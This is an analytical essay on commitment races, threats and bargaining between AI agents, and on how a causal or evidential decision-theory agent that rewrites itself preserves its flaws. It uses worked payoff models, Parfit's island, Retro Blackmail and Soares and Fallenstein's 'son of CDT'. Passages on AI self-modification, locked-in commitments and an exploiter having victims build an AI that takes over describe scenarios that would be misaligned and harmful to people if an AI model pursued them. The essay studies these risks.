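Schelling's letter writers each have to estimate the chance that the other has already signed. A small model shows how much can depend on this estimate. Two agents each choose either to commit without knowing what the other has done, or to wait and respond. If only one commits, the other yields.

| | Rival has already committed | Rival has not committed |
|---|---|---|
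| Commit blind | −*c* (crash) | 0 |
| Wait and respond | −*y* (yield) | −*s* (both wait) |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival has already committed. An agent that commits expects −*pc*. An agent that waits expects −*py* − (1 − *p*)*s*. Committing is better when

*pc* < *py* + (1 − *p*)*s*, which rearranges to *p* < *s*/(*c* − *y* + *s*).

Suppose an agent loses 1 if it yields and 0.5 if both agents wait. If it loses 10 in a crash, the payoffs match the game of Chicken above with ε at 0.5, and the threshold is again 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. If it loses only 2 in a crash, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third. An agent that puts the chance of a committed rival at 20% should therefore wait in the first case and commit in the second.

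The calculation so far assumes that a rival who has not committed yet never will. Suppose instead that such a rival later commits with probability *q* if the agent waits. By waiting, the agent then loses *qy* + (1 − *q*)*s* in the right-hand column instead of *s*, and the same formula applies with this larger number in place of *s*.

| Cost of a crash | Threshold if the rival will not commit later | Threshold if the rival is sure to commit later |
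|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

With these payoffs, fear of what its rival will do later makes an agent willing to accept up to twice the risk of a crash. If both agents have this fear, each makes the other's more reasonable.

In the model, the race also leaves the agents worse off as a group. Suppose the rival will not commit later, and both agents commit blind with a probability equal to the threshold, so that neither can gain by changing its policy. Each then expects −0.53 if it loses 10 in a crash, and −0.67 if it loses 2. If neither could commit, each would get −0.5. The difference is fairly small because each agent has estimated the other's behaviour correctly.

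Mistakes can lead to much larger losses. Suppose an agent would lose 10 in a crash and thinks there is a 2% chance that its rival has committed, when the true chance is 20%. It commits, believing its expected loss is 0.2, but the true figure is 2. Waiting would have reduced that to 0.6, so the agent's overconfidence adds 1.4 to its expected loss. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, believing 20% when the truth is 2%, waits and has a true expected loss of 0.51. Committing would have reduced that to 0.2, so its excess caution adds only about 0.3.

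Whether to commit early therefore depends on a belief about rivals, and an unreflective agent may well get that belief wrong. For example, it may forget that rivals could be reasoning the same way. If the rival is an exact copy with the same information, an agent that concludes "it has probably not committed yet, so I should" can be fairly sure that the copy has just concluded the same, and if both act on that conclusion, they crash. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning in the experiments by Kundu and colleagues suggests that some current systems might miss this.

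An agent with more time could study its rivals and improve its estimate. But if it finds that a rival has already committed, it will give in, and rivals who can predict that it will look have more reason to commit. This discourages agents from gathering the evidence they need to judge whether racing to commit is a mistake.

### Unseen commitments and blindfolds

One objection from readers of Kokotajlo's post is that a rival might be able to end the race by refusing to look, since an unseen commitment gains nothing. In Chicken, if both drivers put on blindfolds in full view of each other, neither has any reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other would not see it happen.

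This limits the argument and rules out many commitments that a hasty agent might otherwise make. But a blindfolded driver still has to dare or swerve, and she must decide based on what she believed beforehand. If she dares, she has committed blind, with the same risk of a crash as before. Refusing to look is itself a kind of commitment, since it works by making the other side adapt to her. Her rival can also still see her, since the blindfold blocks only her own view.

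Drivers may also disagree about how to use blindfolds. One who expects the other to be watching might put on a blindfold and dare. If the other does the same at the same moment, neither sees the danger. A driver therefore still has to estimate *p* to decide whether to wear the blindfold, even though the blindfold was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) gives a version of this objection for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It proposes that an agent could easily resist influence from rivals it merely predicts by not simulating them until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. A more modest claim remained, that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method can stop the small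 overlap from turning into a disaster. That would be useful, but it reduces the damage from the race without removing the reason to enter it.

### Power and flexibility

According to another objection, raw power matters more than bargaining position. An agent that can do at most *X* harm to another cannot use threats to extract a concession that would hurt the victim more than *X*. If *X* is small, threats gain it little, and if *X* is very large, the agent is probably strong enough to take what it wants without bargaining. Threats would then matter mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them.

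This objection would be largely right if a single AI system became far stronger than everyone else, at least in its dealings on Earth. It has less force if several developers have systems of similar ability, or if a weak system can do a great deal of damage. Strength also doesn't always help in bargaining. Schelling gives the example of a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, and a stronger, cleverer man might be less convincing.

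An agent with better foresight is less likely to choose a commitment it will regret. But an agent that spends longer improving its understanding also gives its rivals more time to commit, and if it is the kind of agent that yields, understanding them better will lead it to yield.

One objection is that a binding commitment removes options that an agent might need later. An agent that considers only consequences can still consider long-term ones. People can make oaths fairly lightly because they can break them with some damage to their reputation, but an agent that could bind itself forever should be far more reluctant to commit.

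The model can account for this. If an agent loses *f* in flexibility whenever it commits, the threshold falls to (*s* − *f*)/(*c* − *y* + *s*). With losses of 10 from a crash, 1 from yielding and 0.5 from mutual waiting, a flexibility loss of 0.3 lowers the threshold from about 5% to about 2%. If *f* is 0.5 or more, the agent never commits, so agents that value flexibility enough do not race. But if the agent is certain that its rival will commit later unless it acts now, *f* has to reach 1, the full loss from yielding, before the agent prefers to wait in every case. A system that has not yet imagined how its commitment could go wrong will also underestimate *f*.

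An agent could try to keep its flexibility by making its commitment conditional, for example by promising to retaliate unless it learns certain things. This would help only if it listed the right exceptions, and working them out takes time and thought, which put it at a disadvantage in the race to commit. While compiling the list, the agent may also realise that some rival is going to threaten it whatever it does, and add an exception for that rival, thereby making the concession it was trying to avoid.

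## Threats, refusals and incompatible ideas of fairness

An agent could resolve to ignore all threats rather than write an exception for every rival who might threaten it. This protects it only if rivals believe it will refuse even when giving in would be less harmful to it. Any sign that it might reconsider weakens the protection, so the agent has a reason to make its policy hard to revise. An agent that benefits from making threats has the same reason to commit itself to carrying them out.

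### The island and the bomb

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined both stances in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He too counts something as a threat only if carrying it out would be worse for both sides. A threat-fulfiller always carries out her threats. Parfit imagines a group of people who otherwise never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. These people are also transparent, so others can see their dispositions, much as a rival might read an AI system's code.

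Anyone in this group gains by becoming a threat-fulfiller and announcing it. She can demand the largest share of whatever requires her cooperation, and the others will agree because refusing would leave them with less. She could even threaten to destroy everyone, herself included, unless they become her slaves.

Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when he knows this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller will not threaten someone she can tell is a threat-ignorer, because she would then have to carry out the threat even though this would be worse for her.

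Suppose a man and a woman share a desert island, and the woman is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island. She uses the bomb to make him work for her. Killing her would not help him, because the bomb explodes unless she regularly dials a secret number. She has to leave his life worth living, since otherwise he would lose nothing by refusing, but her power has no other limit. He frees himself by becoming a transparent threat-ignorer. If death is worth 0 to him, slavery 5 and freedom 100, this is a good bet unless the chance of her threatening him anyway is above 95%.

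Parfit remarks that the bomb's owner was foolish not to threaten in advance that she would disregard it if her target became a threat-ignorer. If she had, becoming one would probably have got him killed. So it matters who commits first, as it does in Chicken.

One day the bomb's owner forgets that the other person has changed, and demands a coconut he has just picked. He refuses, knowing that she will carry out her threat, and she blows them both up.

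Parfit concludes that the refusal was irrational, because it was disastrous for the man and better for nobody. It was still rational for him to acquire the disposition that led to it. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that an act is rational if it is rational to make yourself believe that it is. If some false theory told people to make themselves believe that the Earth was flat, that would not show that the Earth was flat.

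The man could have thought about the coconut for an hour and still refused. Parfit assumes that nobody could become a threat-ignorer without coming to believe that ignoring threats is rational, so the man had to change the standards he would later use to judge his decision. An AI system that trained itself to ignore threats might do the same, and so adopt a belief because it was useful. It could avoid this if it had some way to bind its behaviour without changing its beliefs, just as a driver who has thrown out her steering wheel will drive straight on whether or not she believes it is a good idea.

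### Gauthier's opposing view

The philosopher David Gauthier denied that a rational disposition could lead to an irrational act in this way. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition to choose, and that a disposition is rational if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any alternative. By that standard, the man acted rationally when he refused to hand over the coconut, even though he died as a result.

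The case resembles the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent who takes only the full box leaves $1,000 behind. On Gauthier's view, she is right to leave the money. On Parfit's view, she was right to become someone who would leave it, but leaving it is still a mistake.

Gauthier's principle also seems to justify carrying out threats that have failed. The bomb's owner had profited from being a threat-fulfiller, so by the same reasoning it might have been rational for her to blow up the island. Gauthier defended a similar conclusion about nuclear retaliation, but he changed his mind in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). His later test is whether carrying out a plan leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. Keeping a promise usually passes this test, since the other side's cooperation is worth more to the promiser than what she does in return, but carrying out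 a failed threat does not, since the threatener would have been better off never making it.

It is less clear what the later test implies about the man's refusal. He died because he refused, but his life as a slave was barely worth living, and the policy had already given him some time as a free man. If that time was good enough, he may have been better off overall.

This dispute affects what counts as locking in a flaw. By the standard in *Morals by Agreement*, an AI system that keeps refusing threats even when the consequences are terrible may have no flaw. Parfit would say that the system acts wrongly when it refuses but may have had good reason to make itself refuse threats. Both views assume that the system can recognize a threat.

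### Two vows against bullying

The demand for the coconut on the island is clearly a threat, but in ordinary bargaining, a demand that one side considers fair can look like bullying to the other. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these modifications commit them to all-out war.

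Both solutions are standard proposals in bargaining theory for dividing a gain fairly. Suppose two systems have to share 100 hours on a computer, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. System 1 can use all 100 hours, each worth 0.01 to it. System 2 needs only 50 hours for its job, each worth 0.02 to it. Their payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ can therefore each be at most 1, and *u*₂ can be at most 2(1 − *u*₁). If they fail to agree, the payoffs are (0, 0).

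The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains. If System 1 gets at least 50 hours, the product is *u*₁ × 2(1 − *u*₁), which is largest when *u*₁ is 1/2. Giving System 1 fewer than 50 hours would lower its payoff without raising System 2's. The Nash solution is therefore (1/2, 1).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here each could get at most 1, so the two payoffs must be equal. Setting *u* = 2(1 − *u*) gives *u* = 2/3, so the solution is (2/3, 2/3).

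| | Hours for System 1 | Hours for System 2 | Payoffs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | (1/2, 1) | 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | (2/3, 2/3) | 0.44 |

Both solutions can be defended. If System 2 could have used all 100 hours at the same value per hour, both would have given each system 50 hours. Limiting System 2's job to 50 hours removes only options that neither solution would have picked, so a supporter of the Nash solution sees no reason to change the split. A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replies that an even split now gives System 2 all the hours it can use and System 1 only half of what it can use. The two systems could cooperate for years before they met a case in which their definitions of fairness led to different splits.

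If System 1 insists on its 2/3 and System 2 on its 1, they need 116.7 hours in total, but only 100 are available. Both then get nothing, which is worse for each than accepting the other's proposal. If they had made no vows, each could work out whether to insist. System 1 gets 1/2 by giving way, and 2/3 by insisting if System 2 gives way, so it should insist only if it is at least 75% sure that System 2 will give way. System 2 should insist only if it is at least 67% sure that System 1 will give way. Their vows prevent them from acting on these calculations. If the vows also require them to punish the bully, both could end up with less than zero.

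The definitions clash only when each system holds the one that favours it. If System 1 had committed to the Nash solution and System 2 to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, System 1 would have asked for 50 hours and System 2 for 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. But a system that fixes its definition early doesn't know which position it will be in. If these two met repeatedly and took turns having the smaller job, they would clash half the time.

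Neither system was trying to exploit anyone. One reader of Kokotajlo's post reported seeing a similar failure among people, when groups that were trying hard to be rational cut ties with each other because they had coordinated on slightly different principles.

### Refusing some of the time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a forerunner of functional decision theory, thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who act foolishly when an opponent appears to be committed. His example is the Ultimatum game, in which two players can divide $10 if they agree on the shares and otherwise get nothing. Suppose the other player demands $6 and Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. Yudkowsky would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he gains nothing by demanding more than his fair share.

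For any demand *d* above $5, the refuser agrees with a probability just under 5/*d*. The demander's expected takings are then always just under $5, and the refuser's are about (10 − *d*) × 5/*d* dollars.

| Demand | Chance that the refuser agrees | Demander expects | Refuser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5.00 | about $3.33 |
| $7 | just under 71% | just under $5.00 | about $2.14 |
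| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5.00 | about $0.56 |

A demander cannot avoid this by committing earlier, because the chance of agreement depends only on how much he asks for. The policy is also much milder than the vows in Kokotajlo's example, because the refuser usually takes the $4 and, when she refuses, does nothing further to harm the other player.

Against someone who will demand $6 whatever she does, the policy still costs her money, because she expects $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get by always agreeing. It pays only if it discourages enough people from making that demand. Suppose everyone would demand $6 from someone who always agreed, but some would ask for $5 if they knew her policy. The policy then pays if more than 40% of demanders adapt. If those who adapt would have demanded $9 from someone who always agreed, more than one in seven is enough.

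Partial refusal would also help the two systems sharing a computer. If System 1 proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky split, it asks for 2/3 when System 2 thinks System 1 deserves 1/2, so System 2 agrees about three-quarters of the time. Each then expects about 1/2. If System 2 proposes the Nash split, System 1 agrees about two-thirds of the time, so System 1 expects about 1/3 and System 2 about 2/3. Both results are worse than either agreement, but much better than a certain breakdown.

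*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a similar rule for two agents who each commit to a share of a pie before learning the other's choice. Suppose both choose 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each agent's final share *x* satisfies *x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), so each ends up with 47%. Because their claims overlap, each gets three points less than it would from an even split.

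Under this rule, agents lose far more when their demands overlap more. If both agents had asked for 60%, each would have ended up with 20%, and if both had asked for two-thirds, each would have ended up with nothing.

### When the rival reasons the same way

Yudkowsky's policy gives the demander a reason to lower his demand if he adapts to what he expects the refuser to do. The researcher Martín Soto objects that the demander could try to make the refuser adapt instead. Suppose the demander thinks a fair split is $6 for himself and $4 for the refuser. He can treat her insistence on $5 as excessive and agree to an even split only with a probability just under 4/5. She then expects just under $4, less than she would get by accepting his split, so his policy gives her the same kind of reason to give way as hers gives him.

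Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently capable agents would not bargain in a way that rewards whoever thinks one step further ahead. Against an opponent who tried to win that way, he would refuse every offer below $9, so extra cleverness would not help the opponent. Soto accepts that a superintelligence could adopt such a policy but sees no reason to expect that most would. The principle that bargaining should not reward outthinking the other side is itself an idea of fairness, and whether an agent adopts it may depend on its early beliefs. A new superintelligence that believes most others are predicting its behavior and will adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn. It may lose a lot of money by being stubborn, but an agent that refuses to give in to it loses money too.

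Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, makes a similar criticism. An agent commits to a fair demand partly to keep its rival's demand from influencing it, so it can't be very confident that its own commitment will influence the rival. He also thinks a rival that hurts you at its own expense isn't necessarily stupid, since it may be carrying out a commitment that looked worthwhile when it knew less about you.

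The refuser also has a reason to make exceptions. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has a comment from its own author about an opponent who has made himself as incapable of reconsidering as a rock. If he did this before he could take the refuser's policy into account, refusing him seems pointless. She might as well accept $4 instead of the $3.33 she expects from sometimes refusing, and if she yields only to opponents of this kind, she gives nobody who can predict her a reason to become one. But if most agents make that exception, an opponent who turns himself into a rock without thinking about their policies does well, which is the potentially fatal flaw reported in the comment.

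Another participant in that discussion answered that the refusal is aimed at the agent who decided to become a rock, and that agents gain less from becoming rocks if others generally refuse rocks. This works if the earlier agent had even a crude idea of how others would respond. The author thought the answer might be right, since even a simple mind might be able to predict the simpler parts of a complex one, but he became less certain that commitment races end fairly.

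### Whether capable agents would converge

Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from the Prisoner's Dilemma. He developed his decision theory because he doubted that two highly intelligent agents who knew all about each other would have to defect, and he recommends being equally suspicious of commitment races.

DiGiovanni thinks the analogy is weak. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would accept mutual cooperation, and they can reach it if each can commit to cooperating when the other does. A CDT agent can do this as well as any other, for example by running a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In Chicken or the Ultimatum game, the players want different agreements. Becoming more capable helps them reach an outcome they both want, but does not determine which of several good outcomes they should aim for.

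It also would not be enough for all capable agents to adopt the same decision theory. The two systems sharing the computer could both follow EDT perfectly and still disagree about whether System 1 should get 50 hours or 66.7. As DiGiovanni points out, agents with the same theory can differ in how they model a situation, which evidence about their rivals they find most telling, and what shortcuts they take when an exact calculation is too hard. One agent's choice may therefore be poor evidence of the other's.

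Experience might not lead AI systems to the same bargaining policy, because the best policy depends on whom they meet. Suppose every opponent accepts a demand for $5, but some refuse a demand for $6, which leaves the agent with nothing. If opponents accept the higher demand 90% of the time, an agent that makes it averages $5.40. If they accept it only 70% of the time, the agent averages $4.20 and would do better to ask for $5. Two equally capable systems could therefore learn opposite policies from different opponents, and each would have a good record to justify its choice.

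Yudkowsky has also suggested how agents with different ideas of fairness could settle. An agent first proposes the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. If the other agent does not accept, the first proposes 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. The other agent makes a similar series of offers, starting from its own idea of fairness. Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should reach a deal a little worse than the best available but far better than a fight. Neither gains by starting from a greedier position, because agreement then takes more steps, and each step also lowers what the other side offers it.

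Both agents have to agree to this procedure, and DiGiovanni describes a case in which a hostile system would refuse. It is confident that a friendly system will back down rather than fight, and it expects that system to demand more once the procedure has made disagreement less dangerous. The friendly system could promise not to raise its demand, but the hostile one would then have to verify what the friendly system would have demanded without the procedure. DiGiovanni hopes that some form of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, can overcome this problem.

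Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone knows the solution even in principle. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 with little progress, and he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a general theory. The best available policy might be for every agent to race as cleverly as it can, or to combine racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic problem he cannot resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, which rule out some naive proposals.

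The two sides disagree less about theory than about how much to trust capable agents to find a solution that nobody has yet described. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of agents and are therefore safer than aggressive ones. But he doesn't think this outcome is guaranteed. Agents with unusual preferences might consider the risk of aggressive demands worth taking, and systems could become powerful enough for high-stakes bargaining before they are very good at it.

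### Kokotajlo's moderate optimism

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle these situations well, but he is less sure about the systems people will actually build. Experts asked today for an account of rationality would probably offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory, all of which he considers consequentialist in his narrow sense. A system might also pick up poor habits from its surroundings while immature, and understand commitment races only after entering one.

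Even so, he expects things to go better among advanced AI systems than among people. He thinks neither people nor AI systems start out as pure consequentialists unless someone deliberately builds them that way. They are more likely to start with some learned or evolved resistance to exploitation, and an agent that understands commitment races has a reason to move further away from consequentialism. This resistance also changes the incentives for bullies. Aggressive commitments work when most other agents will yield, but if many resist, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and others may unite against it.

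Kokotajlo also notes that some cultures have let people bind themselves by public oaths, and that anyone who broke one lost a great deal of status. Societies have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding exploiters. AI systems could study which of these ideas worked, including between people from different cultures. A wise and careful person might therefore do better in a realistic commitment race than any simple decision theory.

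Kokotajlo considers giving an agent a rule against letting others exploit it, together with a learned test for recognising exploitation. If the test misses some cases, a clever opponent may find them, and if it is too sensitive, the agent will turn down good deals. He prefers a test that the agent can revise through further moral and philosophical reasoning, as long as the agent also applies the test to that reasoning, so that nobody can exploit the agent by persuading it to weaken the test. Even a perfect test would not protect the agent from a rival already committed to hurting anyone who refuses its demands.

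Wei Dai is less hopeful because people are bad at dealing with threats. They give in to bluffs, and governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might do no better, and future threats may be unlike anything in human experience. He also thinks the consequences could be worse than exploitation today, which is limited because exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent revolts. A sufficiently advanced exploiter could instead demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that system take over.

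Kokotajlo replied that AI systems might learn from people and still surpass them, but he accepted much of the worry about deference. He thinks a large part of the probability that AI development leads to terrible conflict comes from systems that defer to people on these questions. Another large part, possibly larger, comes from people building naive consequentialists, whether or not they realise it.

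## What a flawed decision theory builds when it modifies itself

A naive consequentialist loses money because of how it makes decisions, so it would have a reason to change its decision theory if it could rewrite its own code. Programmers might therefore hope to leave that choice to the system. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) accept that an intelligent system would want to improve its rule and could get rid of much of its bad behaviour. They argue that it would still not arrive at a satisfactory rule, because it has to use the flawed one to choose the replacement.

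### A rewrite at time *t*₀

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon on Monday, time *t*₀, and will face Newcomb's problem with an opaque box on Friday. The predictor is right 99% of the time and foresees any rewrite along with the final choice. The agent's calculation of how it should rewrite itself depends on whether the predictor will examine it on Wednesday or already did so on Saturday.

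*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) considers an agent that can modify itself before the predictor makes its prediction. Rewriting itself to take one box would cause the predictor to fill the box, so the agent prefers the new rule on purely causal grounds.

If the predictor sealed the boxes on Saturday, the usual causal argument for two-boxing also applies to the rewrite. A successor that takes both boxes is worth $1,000 more than one that takes only one, however likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there.

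| What the agent could build | Value if the predictor examines it on Wednesday | Value if the predictor examined it on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT | $11,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Always takes one box | $990,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box only if the prediction comes after *t*₀ | $990,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The date-dependent successor does at least as well as the others in both columns, so the agent builds it. But *p* differs between kinds of agent, because Saturday's predictor usually foresaw what the agent would build. Agents that build the date-dependent successor therefore average $11,000 on old predictions, while agents that build a consistent one-boxer average $990,000. If half of an agent's problems involve old predictions, the date-dependent successor averages $500,500 overall.

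A CDT agent that only wants money will not necessarily copy the richest kind of agent, because it values a rewrite only for what the rewrite causes. A rewrite on Monday cannot put money in a box that the predictor sealed on Saturday. Yudkowsky describes a causal agent who becomes an ideal one-boxer by resolving to act like one on every such problem, but she does this because she expects to face predictors who have not yet acted.

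A comment on *Can you control the past*, a forum post about decision theory, calls the result by its usual name, "Son-of-CDT", and says its defect is that it still ignores correlations that existed before the rewrite. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) finds the same pattern with a contract instead of a rewrite. A causal agent will sign a contract to take one box if it can sign before the prediction is made, but not afterward.

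Whether a rewrite can affect a prediction depends on when the predictor got its information, which may be long before it makes the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. From any standpoint after birth, CDT still recommends taking both boxes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* contrasts background facts, such as age and education, with things that an agent's decision theory might affect, such as eye movements or brain activity. Monday's rewrite can influence a predictor who watches the agent's eyes on Wednesday, but not one who has only a birth certificate or a scan from the Saturday before.

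### Copies made before and after the rewrite

The same thing happens when the agent deals with copies of itself. Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Suppose the agent's owner will copy it on Tuesday and have the two copies play each other on Friday. Both copies will contain whatever the agent writes into itself on Monday. Writing in a rule to cooperate therefore causes both copies to cooperate, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, so the agent writes that rule.

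Now suppose the owner made the copy on Saturday, and each copy can rewrite itself on Monday. The agent's rewrite has no effect on the other copy. If the agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it does not rewrite itself to cooperate. The other copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1. The two may still run the same code on Friday, but they will defect against each other because the owner made the copy before Monday's chance to rewrite.

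The agent wants the same things in both cases, but in Soares and Fallenstein's account, it works out what its act would change from a different point. MacDermott and colleagues describe the underlying choice as between two ways of imagining a change of policy when a twin runs the same source code. CDT uses a physical reading, in which the change affects what the code does on this machine. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), uses a logical reading, in which the change affects what the code does wherever it runs. An agent that follows it would therefore cooperate with the Saturday copy without rewriting anything.

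This flaw does not affect every interaction. If the two copies can read each other's current code before they play, a rewrite on Monday can influence the other copy, so a CDT agent has a reason to become a program that cooperates with its double. The flaw remains when the agent deals with anyone who acts on information from before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this includes anyone who has the agent's original source code, who could exploit the flaw deliberately.

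They illustrate this with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a wealthy AI system's original code and a virus that would cost him and the system $150 million each. The virus can be deactivated only if the system pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and, before he decides, can rewrite itself to refuse.

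If the agent would rewrite itself to refuse payment, the researcher could tell from its original code and would leave it alone. But a CDT agent treats his reading of that code as settled. If it thinks he will release the virus with probability *r*, it expects to lose *r* × $100 million if it stays willing to pay and *r* × $150 million if it commits to refusing. So it makes no change, the researcher foresees this, and he releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure of being blackmailed would even pay $49 million to stop others from patching it to refuse.

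The simulation argument for one-boxing offers a possible escape, because a system that might be the copy the researcher is running has a causal reason to refuse. The argument would not help against a predictor who reads DNA instead of running a copy.

### Why the successor finds nothing wrong

After the rewrite, further thought doesn't change the agent's decision rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe the successor as an agent that always does what would have been best according to a causal model drawn up at *t*₀. Suppose that on Thursday someone offers it an upgrade that would make it take one box on Saturday's prediction too. In Monday's model, the Saturday box is already sealed, so upgrading would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. The successor turns it down. It also turns down an offer to go back to ordinary CDT, because Monday's model includes a predictor on Wednesday who would foresee the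 reversal and leave the box empty.

Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it would wish for a different one. CDT has this problem whenever the agent expects to meet a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein also say that CDT is not "self-recommending", a term they take from Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham (*Binding and Its Consequences*, 2010). After the rewrite, the agent no longer wishes for a different rule, but it still responds to old predictions exactly as it did before.

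An agent's preference for its own decision rule is poor evidence that the rule is good. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. If it had to choose among decision theories, it would pick "alphabetical" over "causal" and "evidential", and so would keep its current rule.

A CDT agent also has a reason to rewrite itself as early as possible. If it waits until Friday, it will treat Wednesday's prediction as settled and build a successor that takes both boxes. Each predictor that examines it during the delay costs it $979,000 on average. This pressure to act before reflecting exists even if no rival is racing to make commitments.

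### Agents that argument can still reach

A CDT agent that never rewrote itself might be no easier to persuade. Yudkowsky imagines an agent facing Newcomb's problem on behalf of humanity, with the million dollars replaced by a device that could save the Earth from a black hole. An onlooker begs it to take one box. The agent agrees that it should have changed its rule before the prediction, but thinks it is now too late. It makes the same mistake each time it considers its own reasoning, so it also agrees that it should have become the sort of agent that would change its rule at this point, but thinks it is too late for that as well.

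Yudkowsky sees more hope for an agent whose intuitions conflict. His example is Abby, who reasons sensibly except when she has exactly four options, when she picks the first alphabetically. If she has to choose among four decision rules, she may keep her flawed one because it comes first alphabetically. But if she has two rules to choose from, or five, she can see that her present one loses money and replace it. Similarly, an onlooker might remind a hesitant two-boxer that a prudent agent should not have to pay to have fewer options. Yudkowsky thinks people are lucky to have inconsistent intuitions, because they can use some to criticise others.

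Present language models probably have more in common with Abby than with a pure CDT agent. They have learned from people on every side of the debate, and Kimi's stated views shifted after a short course of training. If a system like this replaced its mixture of intuitions with son of CDT, it would delete the intuitions that someone could have appealed to in order to change its mind. That would be lock-in in the strict sense, since further reflection might well have led the original system to a different view. A pure CDT agent has no such loss when it rewrites itself, because no argument was going to change its mind.

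An agent might also keep CDT simply because it values CDT for its own sake, and refuse to change even before the prediction. Yudkowsky notes that such an agent is consistent only in a trivial way, because it values a style of thinking more than whatever it loses by thinking that way. A developer might accidentally produce such an agent by training a system to take pride in a particular account of rationality.

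Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes that even a superintelligent system could keep a flaw of this kind. What he calls an "Achilles heel" must be a flaw that design or training can introduce, that persists, that causes failures in rare situations, and that does little harm in ordinary ones. Son of CDT seems to fit. Because it does well on every prediction made after the rewrite, it avoids most of the losses that might have alerted anyone to the problem. Casper presents his proposal as a hypothesis and supports it with thought experiments. Soares and Fallenstein's argument concerns an idealised agent that knows its world completely, and an actual system might rewrite itself badly in ways that none of this work anticipates.

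### What an EDT agent would preserve

An EDT agent has no difficulty with Saturday's prediction. Rewriting itself on Monday to take one box gives it favorable evidence about that prediction, so its successor takes one box no matter when the prediction was made. The agent does have trouble with facts it has already learned.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* discusses Parfit's problem of a traveller dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is good at detecting lies will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. If the traveller is an EDT agent, she won't pay once she is in town, because refusing is no longer evidence that he won't rescue her. She would rewrite herself to pay while she was still in the desert, but would see no reason to after reaching town.

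An EDT agent could also protect itself by staying ignorant. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* finds that EDT agents in Newcomb's problem decline to look into the opaque box because they would take both boxes after seeing its contents.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example with larger stakes. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who predicts the system perfectly, learns whether there is a scandal. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse. The message explains this arrangement.

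When the message arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean a loss of $150 million. But as a policy, paying is far worse than refusing. With a 99.6% chance of no scandal, an agent that pays almost always gets the message, so its expected loss is $100.2 million. An agent that refuses gets the message only if the scandal is real, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

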